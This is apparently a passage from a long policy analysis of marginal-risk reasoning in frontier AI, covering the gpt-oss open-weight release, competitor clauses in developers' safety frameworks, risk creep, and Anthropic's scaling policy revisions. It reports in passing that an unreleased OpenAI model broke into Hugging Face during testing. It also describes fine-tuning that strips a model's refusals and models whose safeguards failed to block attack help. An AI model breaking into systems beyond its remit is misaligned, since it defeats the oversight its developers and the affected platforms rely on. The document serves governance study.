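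METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High capability in advance, but it did not publish them. Outsiders can therefore check the comparison with rivals more easily than the claim about absolute risk.

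### The same release against other baselines

| Baseline | What the release of gpt-oss adds |
|---|---|
| The open models of August 2025 | Little |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 alone | Three to five points on SecureBio's tests |
| o3 with its refusals removed | Nothing on most tests |
| A world with no capable open model | Potentially much of what the model can do |
| A closed release of gpt-oss | The same capability, without the developer's control |

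If there were no capable open models, an attacker would still have the internet and whatever help they could trick closed models into giving. If closed models were easy to trick, releasing gpt-oss would add little even to this baseline. Otherwise, it would give the attacker a model that outscored experts on some questions about biological weapons. Test scores don't measure how much that would help someone in a laboratory, and finding out would take trials with human participants.

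The comparison with a closed release also depends on how strong the closed model's safeguards would be. On the long questions about biological weapons, the version that OpenAI published scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. If OpenAI had offered the model only through an API with perfect safeguards, an attacker would have received only refusals. But an attacker could have gotten roughly as much help from the API as from the open weights if anyone could bypass the safeguards in a few hours. OpenAI could have strengthened weak safeguards on an API later, which it cannot do for weights that people have already downloaded.

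OpenAI could have kept the model's weights closed, but it had no control over whether other open models existed. Comparing the model with rivals' open models shows whether releasing it made much difference to what attackers could do. A company that is also deciding how to release a model needs to compare open release with access through an API.

### Releases in 2026

The open baseline has since risen quickly. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August, all from Chinese developers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 the strongest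 open model yet at offensive cyber tasks, though well behind the leading American models. It also reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

Thinking Machines, an American company, released its Inkling models that summer on much the same reasoning as OpenAI. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company removed the models' refusals, tested them, and found no material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company calls such a finding "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, could make harmful capabilities easier to use. This partly fills the gap in the gpt-oss study. The baseline had risen in the meantime, so a finding of no material added risk allowed a more capable model in 2026 than it would have in 2025.

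The sharpest test of the argument came from cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of unknown security flaws, and gave access only to a small group of trusted organisations so that they could prepare. Lambert judges that GLM-5.3 reached the same level in August. In early autumn he argued that an open release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine, "an acceleration" of existing trends rather than a step change. A wave of critical security flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" was the right word.

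His comparison uses a default trajectory as the baseline. If attackers were going to get the capability in August anyway, releasing it in April would have given it to them four months early. The delay had some value because defenders used those months to find and repair flaws before everyone had the tools to exploit them. It is hard to tell from the October disclosures how much the delay helped, since many came from people trying to fix the flaws, and a count of flaws doesn't measure the damage or the share of it due to open models. Still, the low risk that Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 assumed no dramatic change in the balance between attackers and defenders, and by October 2026 that assumption looked much weaker.

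*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) came out in November from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models. It recommends comparing a new model with existing tools and closed models, and accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only duplicates cheap, accessible capabilities. But it says that a comparison at release doesn't show how much harm the model could do afterwards. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, whose stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if someone gets past the safeguards, which later users can weaken further.

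The gpt-oss study had this kind of gap. METR notes that OpenAI's threat model left out, for example, a biology start-up that extensively retrains gpt-oss for its own purposes and then publishes the result. An attacker could then start from a much better model than the one OpenAI tested, even if the start-up meant no harm.

Tse and colleagues ask developers to retest a model whenever they change things like its training method, the tools it can use or how it is released. This helps with a developer's next version but doesn't address changes other people make to weights already released. They also want developers to consider a model's capability, who could get hold of it and where they might use it, and to weigh these against society's ability to absorb the harm. The same weights could then be acceptable in a country with good cyber defences and unacceptable in one without them. This is sensible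 as analysis but hard to act on when people in both countries can download the weights.

Their more practical suggestion is staged release. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A closed stage like this gives the developer a real baseline instead of a hypothetical one. The developer can see what people try to do with the model while it can still stop them, and it has at least one more chance to review small increases in risk that would compound over many releases.

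### The cost of refusing

Defenders of open models reply, with good reason, that if an equally capable model is already available to download, withholding another doesn't hinder attackers but does deprive everyone else of its benefits. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to another company. Researchers can examine its internal workings, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt it to their needs. Few of them could afford to train a substitute. Kapoor and colleagues put the computing cost of the Llama 2 models, which were already modest by the standards of early 2024, at about $6 million. In its comments to NTIA, the software platform GitHub argued that the available evidence of marginal risk did not justify government restrictions.

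Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework doesn't weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks or count the opportunity cost of keeping a model closed. Anyone who defends a release by comparing the new model's risks with those of existing open models should measure its benefits the same way. If gpt-oss gave attackers little that Kimi K2 did not, it may also have given hospitals less than the full list of advantages suggests, though a hospital with only one processor does benefit from a model that can run on it.

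The reply is strongest for a model that is clearly less capable than others already in circulation. It is weaker for a model that is slightly more capable, or equally capable but much easier to run, and it does not support the first release at a new level of capability. In that last case, waiting has drawbacks, but the developer can end the wait at any time by publishing the weights.

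## Safety frameworks that take competitors' models into account

A company that keeps its weights private can argue, much as one that publishes them can, that safeguards cost money, sometimes turn away honest customers, and protect the public less if an attacker can get the same help from a rival. Several developers have written this reasoning into their safety frameworks. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with a published framework and found that at least six compared their own risk with that of competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. The six were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. Anthropic's changing policy is part of a wider debate about whether a careful company should stay at the frontier.

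### The wording of the clauses

The most detailed clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI distinguishes High capability, which makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, from Critical capability, which may open a new one. (Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.) It requires safeguards before releasing a High model, and for a Critical model even during development. But if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, and then meet three conditions:

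- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, had no such clause. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". This is the most the clause could allow. It permits weaker safeguards but still requires some, which is only mildly reassuring for a critical-risk model.

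The other four companies are briefer. The table gives the versions that Williams and colleagues examined.

| Developer and version | What the model is compared with | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | The safeguards OpenAI requires |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with similar capabilities and weaker security | How well the company protects the weights from theft |
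| Meta, February 2025 | A world without "this particular model" | Whether the model counts as a critical risk |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | Whether the model has a dangerous capability, and at what level |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research or existing tools, "such as internet search" | Whether the model crosses a threshold |

The stage at which a company considers rivals' models matters. OpenAI and Google DeepMind can reduce the safeguards on a dangerous model in response to a rival's model, but they still classify their own model as dangerous. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison earlier, while deciding whether a model is dangerous. If the comparison keeps the model from being classified as dangerous, the company has no safeguards to lower and no change to announce.

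Meta's test is the strictest. A model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not happen without it. Suppose two companies release equally capable models on the same day, and an attacker could cause a catastrophe with either one. Neither model is necessary, so neither reaches the threshold. If one company releases a week earlier, its model may reach the threshold while the other's does not. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

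Amazon's framework doesn't make clear whether "existing tools" includes chatbots. If it does, the baseline rises with every release by a competitor, whereas a baseline of search engines and textbooks hardly changes. Microsoft's framework names open-weight models, which make the most defensible comparison because nobody can withdraw them.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind said in its safety framework that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It dropped that line in September, but still said that some precautions have much less social value unless the whole industry takes them.

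In May 2026, OpenAI announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law and has no clause about competitors. It did not replace the earlier Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

By August, problems with the older framework had emerged. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited two warnings: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face during testing, and that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness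 Framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first Critical model and called for stronger rather than weaker safeguards.

### The case for matching a rival

Suppose a rival sells a model that is as capable as OpenAI's but has almost no safeguards. A competent attacker will use the rival's model, so OpenAI's safeguards will stop very few attacks. OpenAI says in its clause that a rival's conduct can "limit the degree" to which OpenAI's safeguards reduce risk. The safeguards still cost as much to run. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced for its most capable models adds about 20% to the computing they need. Strict safeguards also block some legitimate work, such as a vaccine researcher's questions about a virus. If those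 researchers move to the rival, more of the world's AI use ends up on the less protected model. A company in this position could spend the money on something that reduces risk more.

Google DeepMind's version, which concerns the theft of model weights, is perhaps the easiest to defend. Protecting weights against a well-equipped intelligence service is very expensive, and it achieves little if the service can steal an equivalent model from a company with poor security.

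OpenAI's three conditions address some obvious worries. If two companies both adopt the rule that each must remain more protective than the other, they can't drag each other down, because once one has dropped to just above the other's level, neither can lower its protections further. But the rule offers no protection against a company that never adopted it. Williams and colleagues warn that a single defector could set the standard for the industry, and none of the other clauses in the table contains a promise to remain more protective than competitors.

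A company can also weaken its safeguards a great deal and still be more protective than its rivals. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of 100 attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 50, OpenAI could reduce its own to 51 and remain ahead. The number of attempts that get past them would rise from 1 to 49. Only the first condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully rise, could prevent this, so the clause's effectiveness depends on how accurately the company estimates that risk.

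Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their safeguards. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that a company with high standards is better prepared for regulation. Lowering safeguards may also create legal trouble, because a company that once took precautions against a danger will struggle to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen it. OpenAI's promise to acknowledge any change publicly is admirable in other ways, but the acknowledgement would give opposing lawyers useful evidence.

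### Three things a company must establish

According to Williams and colleagues, a company that wants to lower its safeguards in response to a rival's model must show that the model has crossed a capability threshold, that it lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. They found no explanation in the frameworks of how companies would show any of this.

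The first two steps are easier when the rival's model is open-weight. OpenAI could download GLM-5.3, which Lambert judged to be level with Claude Mythos Preview, and test it as thoroughly as its own models. It could also measure how quickly further training removes the model's refusals. But the leading open models have usually trailed the closed ones by some months on cyber tasks, so a company with a new frontier model would more often have to point to a closed rival.

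Some of a closed model's safeguards may be invisible from outside, and two companies may achieve the same protection by different methods. Developers sometimes collaborate on evaluations, which helps, but Williams and colleagues think companies lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, let alone other companies'.

Errors in estimating a rival's capabilities and safeguards are unlikely to cancel out. A company under commercial pressure has a reason to overestimate the capabilities and underestimate the safeguards, and both mistakes make it easier to justify weakening its own safeguards. A company that made the opposite mistakes would merely keep safeguards it didn't need.

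The third step would be difficult even with perfect information about the rival. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list conditions under which total risk would stay the same, including that attackers know about the rival's model and can easily switch to it. Suppose 100 people want to carry out an attack. Of these, 70 would readily use the rival's unprotected model, and the other 30 know only a more famous one. If the company behind the famous model removes its safeguards, the number of attackers with effective help rises by 43%, from 70 to 100, even though the famous model can do nothing that the rival's can't.

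A further condition is that attackers gain nothing from using the two models together. For example, one model might give an attacker an 80% chance of completing the first stage of an attack and a 20% chance of completing the second, while the other model has the opposite strengths. If the stages are independent, the two models are equally dangerous overall, because an attacker with either one alone succeeds 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2). An attacker with both can use each for the stage it does best and succeeds 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). These numbers are invented, but Williams and colleagues think real models would probably have some complementary strengths.

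### Harms that grow with the number of users

A terrorist needs only one good source of help, but other harms happen without an attacker and increase as more people use an unsafe model. Williams and colleagues give examples such as bad health advice, assistance with suicide and "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot seems to contribute to a user's delusions.

Suppose a small company's chatbot has 10 million users and seriously harms 10 in every million of them each year, while a larger company's chatbot has 100 million users and harms 1 in every million. Each harms 100 people a year. If the larger company relaxes its safeguards until its chatbot harms 9 users in every million, it is still more protective than its rival, but it now harms 900 people a year, and the total rises from 200 to 1,000. The additional harm falls on users who had been at much lower risk than the rival's.

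This objection has limited force against OpenAI's clause, which covers only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It would be much stronger against a company that applied the same reasoning to everyday harms such as bad health advice.

The clause is harder to justify for loss of control, because OpenAI's safeguards in these areas include some against models that act against their developers' wishes. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a second with an independent 1% chance raises the total to 1.99%, and ten such models raise it to 9.6%. Each model therefore adds risk even if a rival has already released an unsafe one. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might make one another more dangerous, for example by exchanging code. That possibility is speculative, but the calculation doesn't depend on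 it.

According to the argument from LessWrong, one of only three to ten leading developers can't have a negligible share of the total risk. This argument fails when the developers' risks are large and overlap heavily, but it works much better when they are small. If ten developers each pose a 1% risk, removing one lowers the total from 9.6% to 8.6%, or by about a tenth.

Whether a tenth of a risk is "meaningful" depends on how large the risk is. If an event that would kill a million people has a 1% chance of happening each year, and one company accounts for a tenth of that chance, the company's share is 1,000 expected deaths a year. OpenAI gives no figure for a meaningful increase, so a company could call this share a small fraction of the existing risk while a regulator considered it intolerable.

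### Fixed baselines alongside moving ones

OpenAI's framework uses both a pre-AI baseline (a world without modern models) and a post-AI baseline (a world that already has the most dangerous ones). A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Once a model crosses the threshold, OpenAI's advisers decide whether its safeguards are sufficient. One factor they consider is the "baseline risk from other deployments", which rises whenever a rival releases a dangerous model.

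OpenAI lists this factor separately from the marginal-risk clause. It calls for a review of other companies' models and any public evidence about their safeguards, which is a lower standard than rigorous confirmation, and it does not repeat the three conditions. In principle, a rival's model could therefore influence OpenAI's ordinary judgement of whether safeguards are sufficient without the company announcing that it had lowered a requirement.

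OpenAI uses the fixed baseline to decide whether a model poses a danger, and the moving one to help decide how much to do about it. This is more cautious than using a moving baseline for both, because a model still gets the High label however many similar models exist. *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps the 2021 baseline for biology. Anthropic's 2026 threshold for help with novel weapons uses a later fixed baseline, a world with only the best models of 2023. Those models included GPT-4, so Anthropic's baseline would exclude some help that OpenAI's would count as new.

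*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers make clear which kind of baseline they use, be more open about the factors that contribute to risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk from all models by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

The first of these would take almost no effort. A company could report both comparisons, for example that its model makes a novice four times as likely to succeed as in 2021 but no more likely than with last month's models. The third is much harder because a company can hold back only its own models. To prepare to reduce the combined risk, it would have to agree in advance with rivals and governments on what everyone would do if that risk rose too high.

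### How small increases accumulate

The Frontier Model Forum calls it "risk creep" when many acceptable increases in risk add up. If each allowed increase is a percentage of the current risk, the total grows faster than people might expect. Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1% in a world without AI, and each release may raise the current chance by a tenth. After n releases, the chance can reach 1% × 1.1ⁿ.

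| Release | Yearly chance afterwards | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| Fifth | 1.61% | 10% | 61% |
| Tenth | 2.59% | 10% | 159% |
| Twentieth | 6.73% | 10% | 573% |

If the risk starts at 1% and each release raises the existing risk by 10%, ten releases bring it to about 2.6%. The developer of the tenth model can report the same modest 10% increase as the developer of the first, although the tenth model adds 0.24 percentage points, compared with 0.10 for the first. Six companies each releasing two models a year would pass the tenth release within a year.

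If the rule instead allowed each release to add a tenth of the original 1%, ten releases would only double the risk. A fixed baseline therefore slows the growth even when the percentage is the same, but only a limit on the total risk stops it.

The calculation assumes that every developer uses its full allowance and that nothing else changes. Both assumptions are unlikely to hold, because many releases add almost no risk and defenders improve as well. If better defences removed 5% of the risk between releases, ten releases would multiply it by about 1.55 instead of 2.6. Defences would have to remove about 9% each time to keep the risk level. Accumulation is therefore not inevitable, but a company that looks only at its own 10% allowance cannot tell whether it is happening.

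Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic and distinguish it from a race to the bottom, in which one defection leads many companies to lower their safeguards at once. A sudden collapse would attract attention, but a gradual decline could continue for years, with each decision seeming reasonable at the time. The Forum has suggested that common industry practices might help, although Williams and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what those practices should be.

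### The transport rule

Other industries also use comparative standards, and developers could cite them to defend their clauses. The GAMAB principle in European transport requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. OpenAI's clause works almost in reverse. Suppose one AI model on the market stops 99% of attempted misuse and another stops 50%. If the better model represents the state of the art, GAMAB would require a new model to stop at least 99%. Under OpenAI's clause, the weaker model sets the floor, so a new model that stops more than 50% could pass if the company judged that overall risk had not meaningfully risen.

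Under GAMAB, each improvement becomes part of the state of the art, so the required level of safety can rise but shouldn't fall. A competitor clause, by contrast, lets that level fall whenever a sufficiently capable company is careless.

Even GAMAB would not stop risk from accumulating as new AI models are released. A new signalling system usually replaces an old one, so the railway remains as safe as before if the two are equally safe. But a new AI model is usually sold alongside existing ones, so ten equally safe models could all satisfy the rule while each added to the total risk from loss of control.

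Williams and colleagues found that biology offers a closer parallel to the competitor clauses. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk, whereas work on a new pathogen creates a new danger. The reasoning resembles OpenAI's, but biological laboratories operate under strict outside supervision and cannot decide for themselves that other laboratories' carelessness excuses their own.

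### What an absolute limit would require

An absolute limit would avoid these problems, because a company would have to keep the risk from its own model below a set level whatever its competitors had released. Someone would first have to choose that level. OpenAI defines how large a harm must be to count as severe and asks for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but it doesn't say what probability would be low enough. In its newer legal framework, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", and says it estimates the probability of several kinds of harm. It decides what is acceptable using safety margins, judgement and descriptions of capability, and again doesn't publish a number.

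Suppose a government decided to tolerate a total risk of 1 in 1,000 each year of a catastrophe from AI. If ten developers had one model each, dividing that risk equally would allow each about 1 in 10,000. This might not be fair, since a company with a billion users would get the same allowance as a small start-up, and each newcomer would reduce everybody else's. Allocating the risk in proportion to users would favour the companies that are already largest.

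The developers would then have to show that they were within their share, and statistics alone couldn't show this. To be 95% confident from experience that a yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 years of operation without a catastrophe. Airlines can accumulate a great deal of experience because they make many similar flights, but an AI developer may replace its model after a few months with one that can do things the old one could not.

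The alternative is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. Other industries where failures kill people use safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and described full safety cases as an aspiration. OpenAI doubted that it could yet make safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

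Capability thresholds are a practical substitute for a numerical limit. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical because, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Testers can check this description without estimating the chance of a catastrophe or knowing what competitors sell. But a threshold only triggers safeguards, and the company still has to decide how strong they should be. OpenAI's framework allows it to consider a rival's model when making that decision.

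A company that kept to an absolute limit would bear the burden alone if its rivals ignored theirs, and total risk could still rise past what society had agreed to tolerate. This is a good reason to want common rules, and in late November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. If every frontier developer had to meet them, a company could seldom point to a rival with weaker safeguards. Until then, a developer that invokes a competitor clause decides for itself whether the clause applies, using evidence about its rival that outsiders may be unable to check.

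## The argument that a careful company should stay at the frontier

A competitor clause affects how well a company protects a dangerous model, and a similar comparison with rivals can justify building the model at all. Suppose a careful developer decides that AI is becoming too dangerous and stops. Its rivals carry on with weaker safeguards, and its customers and researchers move to them. The careful developer can no longer study the most capable models or show others how to handle them safely. On this view, the world is safer if the careful developer keeps building.

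Anthropic was founded on this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a carefully run Anthropic could make AI less dangerous overall than it would be without the company. He expects much of this benefit to come from a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy good practices. When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

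Amodei's baseline is a world in which nobody founded Anthropic. The baseline in the company's written policy is a world in which Anthropic has done everything it has done so far, but now pauses while others continue. These correspond to the inaction and stepwise inaction baselines for AI agents, respectively, and can lead to opposite answers.

In an invented example, the chance of a catastrophe would be 10% if a certain careful company had never existed. Its products drew rivals into a faster race, and the chance is now 12%, even after counting the benefits of its safety work. If it quit today, the rivals would keep their new speed but lose its good influence, and the chance would rise to 13%. Staying therefore lowers the risk by one point compared with quitting, although founding the company raised it by two.

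The company's board needs the 13% figure to decide what to do next, while anyone judging the company's record or considering founding a similar one needs the 10% figure. A defender who answers criticism of the record by saying that quitting now would make things worse has switched baselines.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, in September 2023. The company promised to pause if a model was about to reach the next level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. This commitment did not depend on what other companies did, with one narrow exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor"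 was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it.

Version 2, in October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. The exception no longer required the other developer to be malicious or a catastrophe to be imminent. Anthropic said it would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

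The exception was in a footnote, and the company kept describing the policy in absolute terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Governments had moved slowly. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for a single company, since RAND had described its highest standard for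 protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

In most industries, a company that cannot meet a safety requirement has to stop. Anthropic treats its difficulty as a reason to continue because it compares itself with rivals. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

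The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic recommends that developers protect their models' weights even against well-resourced states once AI can dramatically accelerate AI research. Its own plan for that point includes ambitious research on security, detailed logs of AI development and tests of its models' behaviour, but it does not promise to reach the recommended level of security alone.

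Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict requirements for future models and could relax them if competitors were careless. Now it begins with weaker requirements and tightens them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information about competitors, the two rules might produce the same safeguards. When information is poor, the old rule leaves the strict requirements in place and the new one leaves the weaker ones. Since companies often can't see one another's safeguards, the starting point matters a great deal. (Anthropic did not lower any safeguards it already had.)

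Anthropic then made four smaller revisions by July, none of which changed the argument about competitors. In version 3.1, it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. Version 3.2 strengthened the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, by letting it request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required the company to disclose, in general terms, each time it removed material from a public report.

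### When Anthropic can cite its rivals

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each kind of threat, it has to assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. Readers should therefore learn both the level of risk and how much Anthropic changes it.

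More duties apply if Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with competitors. It must then publish what it calls a "marginal risk and ecosystem analysis", which covers:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how the comparison affected its assessment of risk
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or advancing the frontier
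- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the comparison plays a "major role" in the decision, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy cannot approve the report without the approval of both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is a real check, but company staff write the report and decide whether industry-wide risk is high and how much the comparison mattered. Executives who wanted to avoid a vote could describe the comparison's role as minor.

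An appendix describes how competitors' conduct can require Anthropic to do more. In it, a "highly capable" model is one that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
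| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Suppose instead that several companies are close together, and all but one are careful. Anthropic has no clear lead, and not every competitor can show that its risks are contained, so neither commitment to delay applies. One careless company therefore frees Anthropic from having to delay until it matches the careful ones. This may be the usual case, since Amodei says leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

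These commitments may soon matter in practice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the research threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold.

### The Risk Reports

Anthropic published its first Risk Report alongside version 3 in February and another in August. The central argument about misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) in the August *Risk Report* (2026) concerns absolute risk, so whether its claims are true does not depend on what OpenAI or Google DeepMind had released. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment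 across a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment had gone unnoticed, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that other protections would prevent a catastrophe.

METR, an outside reviewer, partly agreed about another danger, the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

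If the absolute risk is low, a company can justify going ahead without mentioning its rivals, because even modest benefits may outweigh a small risk. In July, Anthropic said the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses and reckless ones take over, had not yet arisen. The company is saving its argument about rivals for a time when it can no longer call the risk low.

At that point, the benefits counted in the required analysis would matter much more. They are supposed to include Anthropic's mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. These are reasonable to count, but they come from Anthropic's presence at the frontier, which also has costs. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The analysis must cover how competitors' models compare with Anthropic's, but it does not specifically have to estimate how much Anthropic has sped those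 competitors up. A company could therefore complete the analysis and still leave out the main cost of staying at the frontier.

### How rivals respond

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling those risks unavoidable assumes that rivals' behaviour is fixed, but Anthropic justifies its existence by arguing that it can change how rivals behave.

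Anthropic has some evidence that it can influence other AI companies. Within months of its first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies later added filters like Anthropic's against requests for help with biological weapons. They might have done so anyway, but if Anthropic takes credit for these changes, it should expect rivals to notice when it withdraws a promise. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use version 3 of the policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, especially to pausing, without adding anything in return.

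A leading company can also make its rivals more capable, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley suggests that Chinese developers have begun to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder. If he is right, some of the foreign competition that American companies cite as a reason to hurry came from distilling their own models.

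Rivals can also learn from a leader's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible precaution, and it shows that Anthropic thinks its own work can affect how fast its rivals move.

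The effect of investment is harder to judge. *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Anthropic's stock-market debut in November raised more than $81 billion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Without Anthropic, some of that money might have gone to less careful developers, which would support the argument for staying. But some of it might never have gone into AI, and a successful debut may encourage investors to back more competitors.

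Dearnaley also defends Anthropic with an illustrative example in which things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops very advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if another company in the race does. On those figures, Anthropic would seem to make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

Whether Anthropic makes the world safer by staying in the race depends on its chance of winning and on how much its presence hurries other developers. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% if Anthropic wins and 60% if another developer does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of winning, staying in the race raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 66.7%. But competition from Anthropic might also make every developer rush, lowering everyone's chance of success by the same amount. If that amount is more than about 6.7 points, the world would be safer without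 Anthropic in the race, even though it is the most careful company. The break-even point is the 20-point advantage multiplied by Anthropic's chance of winning, so with an even chance it would be 10 points.

The calculation also shows that the argument fails completely if nobody knows how to build such a system safely, because the careful company then has no advantage and its presence gains nothing. Amodei accepts a similar limit, saying Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible.

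### The pauses of 2026

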